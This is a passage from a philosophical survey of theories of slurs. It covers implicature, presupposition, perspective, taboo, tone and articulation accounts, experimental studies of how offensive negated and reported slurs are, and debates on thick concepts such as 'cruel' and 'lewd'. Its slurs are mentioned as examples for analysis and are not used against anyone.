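Williamson and Potts both classify the second layer as conventional implicature. Williamson takes it to be a claim that could be false, in this case that Germans are cruel, whereas Potts takes it to be a change in the context rather than something true or false. Whiting holds that the speaker implicates a derogatory attitude. William Lycan's *Slurs and lexical presumption* (2015) defends a simpler version, on which slurs have ordinary truth conditions plus the most obvious extra implications. All of these accounts can explain why a slur still conveys contempt when it is embedded in a larger sentence. Similarly, "If Alexis is rich but kind, she will help" still suggests a contrast between wealth and kindness, because "if" makes only the main content hypothetical.

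Hedger argues that contempt doesn't behave like a side comment. If someone says "Even Joe could prove that", the reply "I don't believe that!" challenges the claim that Joe could prove it, not the suggestion that he is a weak student. But Hedger thinks the same reply to "The new clerk is Boche" challenges the contempt. Camp's intuition about a similar reply, "That's not true", is the opposite. She takes it to deny only that the person belongs to the group, leaving the contempt unchallenged. Both can be right in different conversations. The reply is naturally about the clerk's nationality if nobody knows where he comes from, but if everyone knows he is German, only the contempt is left to dispute.

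A better objection concerns how we report what people say. If Jane shouts that her damn phone is broken again, a colleague can report that Jane said her phone isn't working, and for most purposes that report is complete. But "He said that Lessing was German" is not a complete report of "Lessing was Boche". Camp concludes that the contempt is too central to the speech act to be a side comment.

Camp also objects that the theory misdescribes what bigots think. If the slur and its counterpart differ only in what speakers imply by using them, a bigot and a decent person who both know that Lessing was German have the same belief about him. Williamson accepts something close to this, and treats contemptuous thought as a kind of silent communication with oneself. Camp thinks this is backwards, because people choose the word to fit how they already think. She cites psychological evidence that children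 acquire stereotypes before they have concepts in the philosopher's sense.

### Contempt as something taken for granted

Philippe Schlenker's *Expressive presuppositions*, published in the same year as Potts's theory, explains expressive words without a separate dimension of meaning. It treats them as presupposing something about the speaker's state of mind. A presupposition normally has to be common knowledge already, or at least uncontroversial, but Schlenker argues that using an expressive word is enough to satisfy its presupposition. A speaker who says "that bastard Kresge" behaves as though everyone knows he dislikes Kresge, and hearers accept this because he is the authority on his own feelings.

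The theory has to explain why the contempt survives contexts that block other presuppositions. Sauerland (2007), in *Beyond Unpluggability*, shows that it can by comparing "damn" with "I". In "Maria said that I am late", "I" refers to the person saying the sentence, not to Maria. If "damn" is likewise tied to the present speaker, time and world, the contempt survives when the word is embedded.

Bianca Cepollaro and Isidora Stojanovic argue instead that "Boche" presupposes that Germans deserve contempt for being German, a claim about the targets rather than the speaker. This seems closer to what is wrong with the word, and it explains why a speaker's private affection for Germans doesn't make it less offensive. But it gives up Schlenker's explanation of why hearers accept the presupposition, because the authority a speaker has over his own feelings doesn't extend to whether Germans deserve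 contempt.

Even for feelings, acceptance may not be automatic. In a 2020 study, Cepollaro and colleagues found that people judged "that bastard John" less acceptable when nothing in the context indicated why John might deserve the name. Mark Richard objects that people who shout abuse are not trying to add anything to shared assumptions. A driver who insults someone for cutting him off doesn't think his passenger now agrees with him.

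Stojnić and Lepore's sentence "If Germans are inferior for being German, then Lessing was Boche" seemed to count against presupposition theories, because it still expresses contempt. Camp judges similar sentences the same way but notes a caution from the linguist Eric McCready that an "if" clause cancels a presupposition only when the clause states that presupposition. If no descriptive sentence fully captures the contempt in "Boche", then "Germans are inferior for being German" does not state what the slur presupposes, and we should expect some contempt to remain. The argument is therefore weaker than it looks, but presupposition theorists can use this defence only if they admit that they cannot fully state the presupposition.

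### Contempt as a ranking of people

Robin Jeshion's theory, identity expressivism, holds that slurs classify people as well as express a feeling about them. On her account, a speaker who calls Lessing "Boche" says that Lessing is German, expresses contempt for him for being German, and treats this as the most important fact about who he is. Jeshion uses "contempt" to mean regarding people as lesser and undeserving of equal respect, which is more than disliking them.

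*The Pragmatics of Slurs*, by Renée Bolinger, describes Jeshion as appealing to "a semantic rule of use". On this view, a slur expresses contempt because of a convention about what speakers do with the word, not because it adds a claim, so negating the sentence doesn't remove the contempt. Speakers can also express contempt they don't feel, just as a person who says "I'm sorry" apologises even if he isn't sorry.

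In one of Camp's examples, a bigot calmly tells someone to hire two members of a despised group to clean up the yard. A theory that treats slurs like "damn" has trouble with this case because the bigot isn't in a heightened emotional state. Jeshion's theory has less trouble, since ranking people as inferior can be a settled habit. It also accounts for reducing people to their group membership, which Potts's numbers omit, since a person can strongly dislike Germans without reducing every German to his nationality. In 2025 Jeshion defended the use of several mechanisms, so she does not rely on this one alone.

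### Contempt as a perspective

Camp argues that a slur signals the speaker's allegiance to a perspective, which is an integrated, intuitive way of thinking about a group rather than a list of beliefs. A perspective affects which facts about a person stand out, what seems to explain those facts and how one feels about them. Someone who thinks of Germans as "Boche" may notice a German's punctuality and take it as evidence of coldness.

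In the 2014 work, Camp proposes that a speaker who uses a slur performs two speech acts: saying that someone belongs to the group and endorsing the perspective. Either can be the main point. Someone who tells a German "You'll never be anything but a Boche, however many degrees you get" is speaking only to put him in his place, since the German already knows his nationality. This is hard to explain if contempt is only a side comment or a background assumption. In the yard example, the order is the main point, and the perspective explains why the speaker thinks these people are suited to the job.

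The theory also makes projection more flexible. A speaker who uses a slur with "if" or "might" almost always endorses the perspective, but with "not", whether the speaker endorses it depends on what hearers already know. When everyone knows that Lessing was German, "Lessing was not Boche" would be absurd as a claim about his nationality, so hearers take it to reject the perspective, at least for Lessing. Defenders of the identity thesis can therefore give a better answer to Hom's examples than calling them all objections to a word.

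Reports are more flexible still. Camp judges that a speaker can coherently say "John thinks the Boches will have taken over the neighbourhood in a couple of years, but I think it's great that we have such a lively German community". But according to *Inflammatory Language*, "Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood, but I don't think muggle-born wizards are despicable" still offends. The two judgements are compatible if the person reporting Draco offends hearers without disparaging anyone.

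Camp also uses perspectives to explain why decent people feel complicit when they hear a slur. Understanding the slur brings its perspective to mind, so they briefly see the group that way even if they don't want to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a bumper sticker also signals a political perspective but makes nobody feel complicit. This shows that signalling alone doesn't explain complicity, but Camp's explanation depends on the hearer briefly adopting the perspective, which a bumper sticker need not cause. Experiments would have to test whether slurs do cause it. A more general worry is that if context determines which speech act is prominent, the theory can accommodate almost any judgement about a sentence. It does make a firm prediction about conditionals, though, and Camp reports that she can think of no convincing counterexample.

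### Insults and degrees of strength

Insults such as "bastard" are a problem for Potts because they lose their force in some positions. "That bastard Kresge" is always an insult, but Zimmermann imagines a nursery worker who denies that little Kresge is "a real bastard" and expresses pity for him instead. Potts holds that a word after "is" cannot be expressive. This fits "damn", since nobody says "The dog is damn", but "Kresge is a bastard" is grammatical, so "bastard" must describe Kresge somehow. The word probably doesn't have two unrelated meanings, because in both positions it shows the speaker's point of view and is hard to paraphrase. Zimmermann suggests that grammar turns the feeling into a property, roughly being someone the speaker doesn't like. But the descriptive layer would then depend on the expressive one, which Potts's theory rules out.

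Purely expressive theories of swear words also have difficulty explaining valid inferences. From "If George is a bastard, he will be fired" and "George is a bastard", it follows that George will be fired. For the inference to be valid, "bastard" must contribute the same thing to both premises, yet only the second premise insults George. Hom makes a similar argument against these theories. The argument doesn't undermine a two-layer theory of slurs, because the descriptive layer is the same in both premises and makes the inference valid. From "If Lessing was Boche, he read Luther" and "Lessing was Boche", it follows that he read Luther, just as it would with "German".

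Camp offers further evidence that slurs and insults need different treatments. A speaker can say "I consider John a saint, but if he ever cheats me, I'll crush the bastard like a bug" without now feeling any contempt for John. But if he says "I think Germans are wonderful, but if the new clerk is German, the Boche will be running the accounts in no time", he is already disparaging Germans. "Boche" is also much easier for an editor to deal with, because "German" can replace it, while "bastard" has no neutral counterpart.

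Slurs for the same group can differ in strength. British soldiers called Germans "Jerry" as well as "Boche", and "Jerry" was usually the milder word. Potts can assign the words different intervals, although this records the difference without explaining it. Williamson can say that the words imply different things about Germans, and Camp can say that they signal different perspectives. The difference is harder to explain on a theory where every slur for Germans presupposes only that Germans deserve contempt for being German. Such a theory would need to add degrees of contempt or explain the difference by something other than the words' meanings.

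The philosopher Paul Saka, whose account of slurs combines a belief with a feeling, appeals to the history of each word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the history then provides the whole explanation and the feeling adds nothing. This doesn't seem to follow, because history also explains why "chair" means what it does, and the meaning still explains how people use the word. But the objection would succeed if hearers reacted differently to two words that expressed exactly the same contempt.

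### What a substitution leaves out

If any of these theories is right, replacing "Boche" with "German" preserves the truth conditions of most sentences. Developers of rewriting systems hope for something similar when they separate style from content. But if descriptive ineffability is real, the editor cannot paraphrase exactly what the replacement removed.

Mildenberger defends descriptive ineffability by examining how paraphrase changes an insult. Most people find "Hans is German and despicable because of that" mainly false, whereas they take the slur as an attack. "Hans is German and therefore all he eats is cabbage" is merely ridiculous. Mildenberger observes that a paraphrase loses force as it gets longer, so it does not help to list the bad traits and the treatment that Hans supposedly deserves, as Hom's theory does.

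The linguist Bart Geurts, who doubts that expressive words are especially hard to paraphrase, objects that Potts's indices look like ordinary claims about feelings written in numbers. If "Boche" moves an index to [−1, −0.6], he argues, we could just say that the speaker feels negatively about Germans to that degree. Potts replies that an index is an entity, not a proposition, so it can't be paraphrased any more than Chris Potts can.

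Mildenberger finds this reply strained. He argues that "Hans is a Boche" does not seem to follow from "Hans is German and despicable because of that" and "I now feel negatively towards Hans to the degree [−1, −0.6]". He concludes that these two sentences still lack the force with which "Boche" expresses the feeling.

A simpler explanation is that describing an act is different from performing it. "I intend to pay you, and I accept an obligation to pay you" may describe everything a promise involves, but a person who says it has not necessarily promised. Nobody concludes from this that promises contain something indescribable. Similarly, "The speaker expressed contempt for Germans" could completely describe what someone did with "Boche", even though saying it insults nobody.

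Mildenberger argues, however, that positive expressive language, such as titles of respect and terms of endearment, is not as hard to paraphrase as insults are. Addressing a judge as "Your Honour" is also an act, so if he is right, the difference between acting and describing cannot alone explain why insults are especially hard to paraphrase.

An editor can still use the distinction. "Lessing was German" keeps the classification and drops the contempt. "The speaker used a term of abuse for Germans in saying that Lessing was German" also records that the speaker was abusive, without repeating the abuse. What else the editor can write depends on the theory. On Williamson's view, the editor can state and refute a definite claim about Germans. On Jeshion's, the editor can report an attitude. On Camp's, any description will be incomplete, because a perspective has no fixed list of contents.

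Removing an offensive word can sometimes change the descriptive layer too. Sauerland imagines that Thomas owns a fat cat, which he believes is a dog. Thomas worries that it never barks, and one day it makes a barking noise. In German, a speaker who knows it is a cat can truthfully say that Thomas is happy that his dog barked, because "dog" can reflect what Thomas believes. Sauerland finds that this reading disappears if the speaker says "his damn dog", which implies that Thomas really has a dog. Deleting "damn" therefore removes the speaker's irritation and also allows the sentence to be true when Thomas has no dog.

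## Offence from word choice, taboo and sound

A minority of philosophers think that "Boche" and "German" mean the same thing, and that neither word has a second layer of meaning. On this view, the contempt in "Boche" must come from something other than its meaning, such as the sort of people who say it, a taboo against saying it, or the associations its sound has picked up. This would explain why nobody has paraphrased the contempt satisfactorily, since it isn't part of what the word means.

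### Talking like a bigot

Nunberg (2016) argues in *The Social Life of Slurs* that a word becomes derogatory because bigots use it, which reverses the usual explanation of why bigots use slurs. In one of his examples, a university dean warns that young academics who put teaching ahead of research "ain't gonna get tenure". "Ain't" means the same as "isn't", but deans don't normally say it. By borrowing the word from working-class speech, the dean suggests that his point is obvious even to people without a doctorate. Nunberg calls this a ventriloquistic implicature. Similarly, a speaker who says "Boche" where most people would say "German" borrows a word from people who despise Germans, and so sides with them.

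This explains why bigots use slurs among themselves when nobody is there to insult, since they are showing each other that they belong together. It also explains why negating a sentence doesn't remove the contempt, since someone who says "Lessing was not Boche" still borrows the bigots' word.

But the comparison with "ain't" fails when the speakers are bigots. Two people who grew up saying "ain't" suggest nothing by using it with each other, but two men who always say "Boche" are still contemptuous when they discuss their German neighbours, even though neither is imitating anybody. Accidental uses are also a problem for the comparison. If a dean who is trying to hide his background lets slip an "ain't", he reveals where he comes from but doesn't imply that his point is obvious. A man who is trying to watch his language still disparages his neighbours if he lets slip that he sold his house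 "before the Boches moved in".

Renée Bolinger's account in *The Pragmatics of Slurs* avoids these problems because it doesn't require imitation. It explains the offence by the speaker's choice of a slur over a neutral alternative. She knows both words and knows that people associate the slur with contempt, so choosing it is evidence that she endorses that contempt. It is therefore rational for hearers to take offence, even if it turns out that she didn't mean any.

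Falbo, in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*, argues that Nunberg and Bolinger give too much importance to the neutral word that the speaker could have used. The child in Williamson's example grows up hearing only "Boche", so has no other word to choose. The same can be true of a whole community. Lepore and Stone, in *Pejorative Tone*, report that they know of many cases in which people always use the slur, even when they feel indifferent or friendly towards the group. Suppose a child from such a community tells a visitor "You're the first Boche I've ever met." Bolinger can say that the visitor's offence is rational if the visitor can't tell which words the child knows. But if the visitor knows that the child has no other word, and still finds the remark demeaning, the child's choice of word can't be the reason.

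### A taboo that covers quotation

In 2013 Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore proposed that the only thing slurs have in common is that people prohibit them. On this theory, called prohibitionism, the group a word refers to can usually decide to prohibit it, because what others call a group matters to its self-determination. The prohibition needs some agreement to succeed. Anderson and Lepore note that Jesse Jackson regarded "black" as a slur, but his view didn't catch on. Once a word is prohibited, anyone who utters it violates the prohibition, and the violation offends. Matthew Stone at first doubted that a bare prohibition could explain how much slurs hurt, but then he remembered that he had once found no insult more infuriating than being called "Matt" instead of "Matthew".

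The theory's main advantage is that it explains why quoted slurs offend. A taboo on saying a word normally applies to quoting it too, which is why a parent will correct a child even for quoting an aunt's swearing. Lepore and Stone exaggerate when they add that the *New York Times* and every major American broadcaster categorically forbid slurs, quoted or not. Lepore's later paper, *Inflammatory Language*, describes an essay that the *Times* published in 2021 with a racial slur spelled out. But the editors attached a note to warn readers and explain their decision, so they evidently expected the quoted word to offend.

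Lepore has since given up prohibitionism, and some of the best objections to it are his. Many taboos produce nothing like the offence of a slur. Jewish tradition prohibits uttering the four-letter Hebrew name of God, but nobody thinks the name is a slur. People once avoided naming the devil for fear of summoning him. In the nineteenth century the Russian Empire banned Ukrainian, Polish, Lithuanian and Belarusian, but breaking the ban did not in itself insult anyone. The theory also seems to reverse cause and effect, since people presumably prohibit slurs because the words are offensive. Anderson and Lepore could answer that different groups have different reasons for prohibiting a word, but then those reasons explain the offence and the prohibition only adds to it.

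Liu raises a further difficulty with "Monday", the Boston code word, which was derogatory although nobody had prohibited it.

### Blooms, blossoms and slurs

Lepore and Stone keep the prohibition but offer reasons for it. They return to Frege's idea of colouring, which they call "tone", and argue that it is not a kind of meaning. They model tone on the difference between "blossom" and "bloom". According to the Oxford English Dictionary, "blossom" suggests fruit to come, while "bloom" suggests the plant at its most beautiful. But a red maple can be in bloom in spring even if it looks its best in autumn, and a speaker can praise a cherry tree's blossoms and add that she doesn't mean to suggest there will be fruit. By contrast, a speaker who says "She is poor but honest" can't coherently add that she doesn't mean to suggest any contrast.

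A word's tone can come from almost anywhere, including dead metaphors and the people who used the word before. The writer Cathleen Schine, whose family often accused her of flying off the handle, began to picture herself as an axe blade flying through a blue sky. A hipster who calls dollars "clams" evokes the Los Angeles of film noir, and a speaker who uses a slur may evoke people who tried to destroy the group it refers to. Lepore and Stone compare slurs to the swastika, which Germany bans by a special law. They argue that if the swastika had a meaning the way words do, Germany could rely on its general laws against anti-democratic advocacy. This isn't a strong argument, because legislators often ban specific things to make a general law easier to enforce.

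Lepore and Stone have a better argument for keeping tone and meaning apart. Speakers and hearers have to coordinate on what words mean. If one person says "It's raining" and another takes this to mean that it's snowing, somebody has made a mistake. But if someone calls Bob a bulldozer and a listener adds that he flattens anyone who disagrees with him, the speaker may gladly accept this without ever having thought of it. Listeners can keep extending the comparison from their own experience, and there is no point at which they have fully understood it. Lepore and Stone think that hearers respond to slurs in a similarly open-ended way.

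If a word's tone consists partly of associations that each hearer supplies, then part of the contempt in "Boche" would belong to the hearer, and it is hard to see how a speaker disparages anyone by tone. This objection is close to Dummett's complaint that Frege had made colouring private.

### The case against pejorative content

Stojnić and Lepore reject any theory on which a slur encodes or conveys something contemptuous. They give four main arguments, the last of which also counts against prohibitionism and accounts based on tone.

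Stojnić and Lepore start from slurs like "Boche" and "Jerry", which target the same group but differ in strength. Philosophers usually define slurs with a formula that has a gap for the group's name, which gives both words the same meaning. A content theorist could instead assign each word a different content. Stojnić and Lepore reply that competent speakers often disagree about which of two slurs is worse, though both sides know what the words mean. A slur can also become milder over time without any apparent change in meaning.

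This reply is not very convincing. Competent speakers might also disagree about whether "livid" is angrier than "furious", even though both words plainly describe anger. The two sides also dispute whether "Boche" kept its meaning as it grew milder. The argument does succeed against theories that offer only the formula.

The second argument concerns denial. Simplified, it runs:

1. If the contempt were part of a slur's conventional meaning, it would be incoherent to use the slur and deny the contempt, as it is to say that something lasted two weeks but not a fortnight.
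2. Whatever contemptuous content a theorist proposes, a speaker can coherently use the slur and deny that content, for example by saying "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods".
3. So the contempt is not part of the conventional meaning.
4. If the contempt were only a conversational suggestion, the denial would cancel it.
5. The sentence still stings after the denial.
6. So the contempt is not a conversational suggestion either.

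The argument is valid if those are the only two ways to convey content. Few people would deny that the sentence still offends, and most of the disagreement is about whether it is coherent.

The third argument is that slurs still offend when quoted, although their meaning should play no part there. Stojnić and Lepore extend this to sentences that explain what a word means. They hold that "'Mudblood' means mudblood" still offends, whereas "'*Vous*' means *vous*" isn't polite to anyone.

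Stojnić and Lepore's last argument relies on words that only resemble slurs. In 2020 a communications professor at the University of Southern California was lecturing on filler words such as "um" and "er". He explained that Mandarin speakers often use their word for "that" in the same way, and then said the word, which sounds like an English racial slur. A group of students protested that hearing it had caused them pain, though the same word upsets nobody when it is written in Chinese characters. According to Stojnić and Lepore, nobody was confused about which word he had said, because he had announced the word and its language beforehand. He had neither used nor mentioned a slur, so the students can't have been reacting to a slur's meaning, to the violation of a taboo on it, or to its tone.

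In 1999 an aide to the mayor of Washington described a budget with an old word for "stingy" that resembles the same slur but has no historical connection with it, and a colleague complained. The journalist Andrew O'Hehir at first found the controversy ludicrous, but later decided that the word "carries a permanent taint". In an Australian advertisement, Krispy Kreme replaced two letters of "congratulations" with doughnuts, so that part of the word spelled a racial slur. The company withdrew the advertisement and apologised. Images can also offend by resemblance. A manufacturer recalled toy pandas from Canadian Christmas crackers because they carried the manji, a good-luck symbol that is the mirror image of a swastika.

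### The articulation account

Stojnić and Lepore conclude that a slur's offensiveness consists of negative associations with its particular sound and spelling, which they call its articulation. These associations come from history and culture, and vary between people and over time. On this account, the slur "mudblood" and the neutral term "muggle-born" could be exact synonyms. The account also explains why quoting a slur doesn't remove the offence, since a speaker can't quote a word aloud without making its sound.

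It also explains why changing the form of a word can soften it. Writers mask slurs with asterisks, as in "mudbl\*\*d". A reader of "'You mudbl\*\*d,' Draco yelled" still learns what Draco called Hermione, but feels less of a jolt. Mispronouncing a slur so badly that nobody recognises it has a similar effect. Hearers who work out what the speaker was trying to say may well condemn him for trying, but Stojnić and Lepore compare them to someone who feels no blow because the attacker's punch missed.

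In Stojnić and Lepore's most striking example, Chinese writers could write the name of the Yao people with different characters that sound the same. One contained the component for "person" and another the component for "beast", and only the second was offensive. Stojnić and Lepore take this to show that the offence belongs to the spelling and not to the word or its meaning. But the component means "beast", so a literate reader can see that the writer has classed the Yao with animals, which is surely why the character offended people. The example therefore supports a content theory at least as well as it supports theirs.

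### Ratings of negated and reported slurs

Most of these arguments rely on philosophers' own sense of what is offensive. Carrus and Panzeri (2016), in *Slurs and Negation*, tested some of the same judgements on 132 Italian undergraduates. The students first rated 32 single words from 1 ("not at all offensive") to 7 ("extremely offensive"). Eight were slurs, including *crucco*, an Italian slur for Germans, and eight were their neutral counterparts. The rest were eight ordinary insults and eight harmless words such as "cyclist". The students then imagined overhearing a stranger say a sentence containing one of the words, and rated how offensive the speaker had been. Neutral counterparts averaged 1.73 on their own, and the harmless words 1.10. The averages for slurs and insults were:

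| Where the word appeared | Slurs | Ordinary insults |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 4.61 | 4.74 |
| In a question | 4.49 | 4.58 |
| After "if" | 4.34 | 4.86 |
| In a report of what someone said | 3.83 | 3.63 |
| In a negated sentence | 3.05 | 2.19 |

The results for slurs in questions and conditionals are what philosophers would expect. But ordinary insults scored just as highly in those sentences, even though "If Leo is a bastard, he will be late" disparages nobody. The students were probably rating how rude the speaker sounded, which measures offence rather than derogation.

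The low score for negated slurs surprised Carrus and Panzeri. They suspected that students had taken "Leo is not a …" as an objection to the word, and tested this by asking another 100 students to complete negated sentences. In 33% of the completions for slurs, students objected to the word rather than denying that the person belonged to the group. The figure was 23% for *crucco* and almost half for the most offensive slurs.

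By a rough calculation, this could explain most of the drop. If a third of the students in the first study had read the sentence as an objection and given it a 1, and the others had given it the 4.34 that slurs received after "if", the average would have been about 3.2, close to the actual 3.05. This assumes that nobody who read it as an objection found it even slightly offensive, which favours the explanation. The explanation also doesn't account for why the ratings of ordinary insults dropped even further.

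The scores for single words are also a poor baseline, because rating a word is different from rating a speaker. *How bad is it to report a slur?* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and Bianchi, 2019) added the missing comparison between words on their own and words in sentences, using three online studies in Italian, also with a scale from 1 to 7. Participants rated slurs as more offensive than insults when the words appeared on their own. In simple sentences like "Peter is a …", they rated slurs as less offensive than on their own, and insults as more offensive. No theory of slurs had predicted this. Cepollaro and colleagues propose that a slur in a sentence also gives information about which group someone belongs to, whereas an insult conveys little besides the insult itself.

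Their third study compared a speaker who says "Peter is a …" with one who says "Sue said that Peter is a …". Reporting the slur was less offensive than using it directly, but still offensive. They count the reduction against prohibitionism, since a speaker who reports a slur violates the taboo just as fully as one who uses it directly. Stojnić and Lepore cite the same work as evidence that slurs offend even when speakers are not using them in the ordinary way. Both interpretations are fair, because reporting the slur reduced the offence without removing it.

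This result is hard to explain by taboo or sound alone, because the word sounds the same in every sentence. In a follow-up, *Slurs in quarantine*, Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues (2024) compared direct quotation, as in "Sue said: 'Peter is a …'", with indirect reports. Both were less offensive than the plain sentence, but for slurs, direct quotation was the less offensive of the two. The researchers suggest that speakers use quotation marks to dissociate themselves from the slur. Hearers apparently consider whose word it is as well as how it sounds. Stojnić and Lepore can reply that people were judging the speaker rather than the word's sting. This is possible, since Carrus and Panzeri explicitly asked about the speaker.

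None of the other theories fits perfectly either. Carrus and Panzeri think that the lower score for reports favours presupposition theories, because "said that" can attribute an assumption to the person quoted. But if that were the explanation, the offence should disappear, and it fell by only about a sixth. Tenchini (2021), in *Words in Motion*, also used a questionnaire on reported slurs and concluded that no single theory could settle the matter.

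### Jeshion's reply

Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, thinks a theory of slurs shouldn't have to explain all of this with a single mechanism. She agrees that a slur's content can't explain why people object to quoted slurs or to a Mandarin filler word. Stojnić and Lepore infer from this that content theories have failed, but she replies that their inference assumes a theory may use only one mechanism, and she finds no argument for this in their book. On her own theory, speakers disparage people by expressing contempt, which is part of what slurs conventionally do. Further offence comes from the stereotypes a slur brings to mind, the group's history of oppression and the violation of a taboo. To explain the offence caused by words that merely sound like slurs, she points to Jesse Rappaport's proposal that the brain processes slurs in a special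 way, starting from their sound.

To separate derogation from offence, Jeshion imagines two homophobic friends alone with a man they believe is gay. He barely understands English. One of them calls him a slur he has never heard, and he will never meet anyone else who has associations with it. Nobody is offended or ever will be, yet the friends have clearly derogated him.

The articulation account has trouble with this case. The two friends had associations with the sound of the slur, but so did the students in the lecture on filler words. The cases differ because the friends did something to the man, whereas the professor disparaged nobody. Stojnić and Lepore treat whether someone who triggers the sting has done anything wrong as a further question. That is reasonable, but they then also need something besides articulations to explain what a speaker does with a slur.

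An experiment with invented words supports the same conclusion. Bianchi, Carnaghi and colleagues found in *On the descriptive and expressive function of derogatory Group Labels* that derogatory labels indicated group membership about as well as neutral labels did, but were more offensive than general insults. Because the words were invented, old associations with their sounds can't explain the result, though participants might have formed new ones quickly. Participants who were prejudiced against a group found the labels for it less offensive. This suggests that derogation and offence are different, because otherwise a slur would disparage people less when its audience was more bigoted.

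Jeshion also disputes the argument from denial. She accepts that a speaker can use a slur and coherently add "but I don't believe they are despicable", because contempt is a way of looking down on people and not a belief about them. Contempt has no characteristic feeling, and people can be unaware of their own. But she finds it incoherent to use a slur for someone and then profess love for the group it targets. That sounds to her like a desperate attempt at what the philosopher Jennifer Saul calls a figleaf, a remark meant to cover up bigotry. Figleaves work better with coded language. A politician who says "inner city" to suggest Black neighbourhoods can add that he loves Black people without contradicting himself, because "inner city" also has an innocent use.

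Stojnić and Lepore think a speaker can coherently profess love for Germans while using a slur for them, but not while calling them "damned Germans". Jeshion hears no difference. She tested the sentences with real slurs, because she thinks fictional ones like "mudblood" make it easier to misjudge what sounds coherent. This is a fair criticism, since nobody has grown up hearing "mudblood" as an insult. But it is hard to see what would prove her own position wrong, because if a speaker sincerely professes love for Germans while calling them "Boche", she can always say he is blind to his contempt.

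On the whole, Jeshion has the stronger argument. Stojnić and Lepore are right that no contemptuous content explains the reaction to the Mandarin word, and their account of that reaction is plausible. But it doesn't follow that slurs have no such content. Jeshion admits that theorists can't add mechanisms whenever they like, and she doesn't say exactly when they can. But there was already good reason to expect two explanations here, because "Monday" derogated people without offending them, and "Falklands" offends people without derogating them. Jeshion also observes that outrage over sound-alikes is extremely rare except for one English slur. Even if Stojnić and Lepore can add a few more examples, they seem a poor basis for a general theory.

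### Slurs that nobody hears

If derogation doesn't require offence, someone can presumably do wrong by using a slur even if it has no effect on anyone. DiFranco and Morgan (2023), in *No Harm, Still Foul*, defend this with two kinds of case. In one, two bigots use a slur in private conversation, but both are already as prejudiced as they can be, so the word doesn't change their attitudes or behaviour. In the other, an equally extreme bigot mutters the slur to himself, or just thinks it. Most people would still say these bigots are doing something wrong.

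One might reply that the bigots keep their prejudice alive by talking like this, but DiFranco and Morgan answer that something else, such as social media, might be enough to do that. They also point out an odd consequence of judging slurs only by their effects. Muttering a slur might make a mildly prejudiced person worse, but an extreme bigot can't get any worse, so only the milder person would be doing wrong.

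A rule consequentialist, who judges acts by whether they follow rules with good overall effects, could say that the bigots break a useful rule against slurs. But a rule with an exception for private use might be at least as useful. DiFranco and Morgan imagine that all racists live on an isolated island, where they enjoy racist jokes and can't harm anyone else. A rule that allowed such jokes only on the island might do more good than harm, but the jokes would still seem wrong. A consequentialist can answer that these intuitions come from ordinary life, where slurs usually have effects, and that we shouldn't trust them in such artificial cases. That answer is partly convincing, but excusing only the worst bigots is still odd.

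DiFranco and Morgan's own explanation is that some attitudes are wrong in themselves, and that expressing an attitude is wrong if having it is wrong. They argue that people have a duty to be open to seeing what is good in others, and not to regard them with hostility without good reason. On their definition, expressing an attitude requires both showing and endorsing it. A bigot who says "I hate gay people" does both, but a patient who admits the same thing to her therapist and wants to change shows her hatred without endorsing it.

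DiFranco and Morgan's view also shifts the burden of proof to the speaker, who has to show that he wasn't expressing contempt. If slurs were wrong only because of their effects, the people they target would have to show that a particular remark had harmed them. But the account still refers to hearers, because they define a slurring act as one that a member of the targeted group could reasonably interpret as disparaging them for belonging to it. If a man mutters "Boche" in an empty room, whether he has slurred anyone depends on how a German could reasonably interpret it.

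## Thick concepts and whether description can be pulled from judgment

The slur "Boche" has a neutral counterpart, "German", so philosophers can ask what the slur adds. English has no neutral word for exactly the acts that "cruel" covers. Someone who calls a prank cruel condemns it and also describes it, since a prank is hardly cruel unless somebody suffers or might suffer. "Rude" and "lewd" are similar. Philosophers call the concepts behind these words thick. Thin concepts, such as good, bad and wrong, evaluate a thing while describing very little about it.

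Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He held that such concepts are guided by the world and also guide action. Whether a prank was cruel depends on what the pranksters did, and if it was cruel, that is usually a reason not to repeat it. Kirchin's *Thick Evaluation* (2017) gives a non-moral example. Someone who calls a cliff edge dangerous gives a reason to keep away from it and also suggests that it is high or crumbling, whereas someone who says "It would be wrong to walk there" gives only the reason.

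Separabilists think that a thick concept has a descriptive part and an evaluative part that can be separated, at least in principle. Inseparabilists think it has no such parts. If inseparabilists are right, nobody could remove the judgement from "cruel" and keep a purely descriptive meaning.

### Foot on rudeness

In 1958 Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to attack the principle, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume, that purely descriptive premises cannot entail an evaluation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* reconstructs her argument. Foot thought it would be inconsistent to accept that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect but deny that it is rude. Calling a remark rude condemns it, so on her view a description can entail an evaluation.

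R. M. Hare replied that the same reasoning would work for a slur. "Lessing was a native of Germany" would entail that Lessing was Boche, and anyone who accepted that conclusion would have to despise him. Hare thought that people who reject the contempt say "German" instead, and that a neutral word for rudeness is possible even though we lack one. The thick term "lewd" supports his point even if slurs work differently, because someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad in it.

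Foot compared people who avoid a word in this way to someone who dislikes the word "prune" and insists on "dried plum", even though the fruit is still a prune. This works as a point about truth, but it weakens her original argument. If "The dance is lewd" can be true when there is nothing bad about the dance, then the condemnation isn't part of what makes the sentence true, and Foot has only derived one description from another.

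### McDowell's outsider

The best-known argument against separating description from judgement comes from a 1981 essay by John McDowell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives a general version, which for "lewd" becomes:

1. Suppose that "lewd" consists of a non-evaluative description, which fits all and only the lewd things, and an attitude of disapproval.
2. Then an outsider who had grasped the description could tell which new things the insiders would call lewd, without understanding why they disapprove.
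3. No outsider could do this.
4. So "lewd" does not consist of two such parts.

The outsider can't enter into the relevant sexual morality even in imagination. She might be an anthropologist who has noted that the insiders call one dance lewd and a very similar dance charming. Her notes cover the dances she has seen, but the next one will differ from them, and she has no idea which differences matter. Williams accepted the argument but did not think she would have to share the insiders' outlook, only to "grasp imaginatively" what they use the word for.

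McDowell also offered an explanation of why the outsider fails. Cruelty may be shapeless, meaning that cruel acts have nothing in common that one could state without evaluating them. Most philosophers accept that values supervene on other facts, so two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some non-evaluative respect. This is compatible with shapelessness, because supervenience doesn't guarantee that all cruel acts share a non-evaluative feature.

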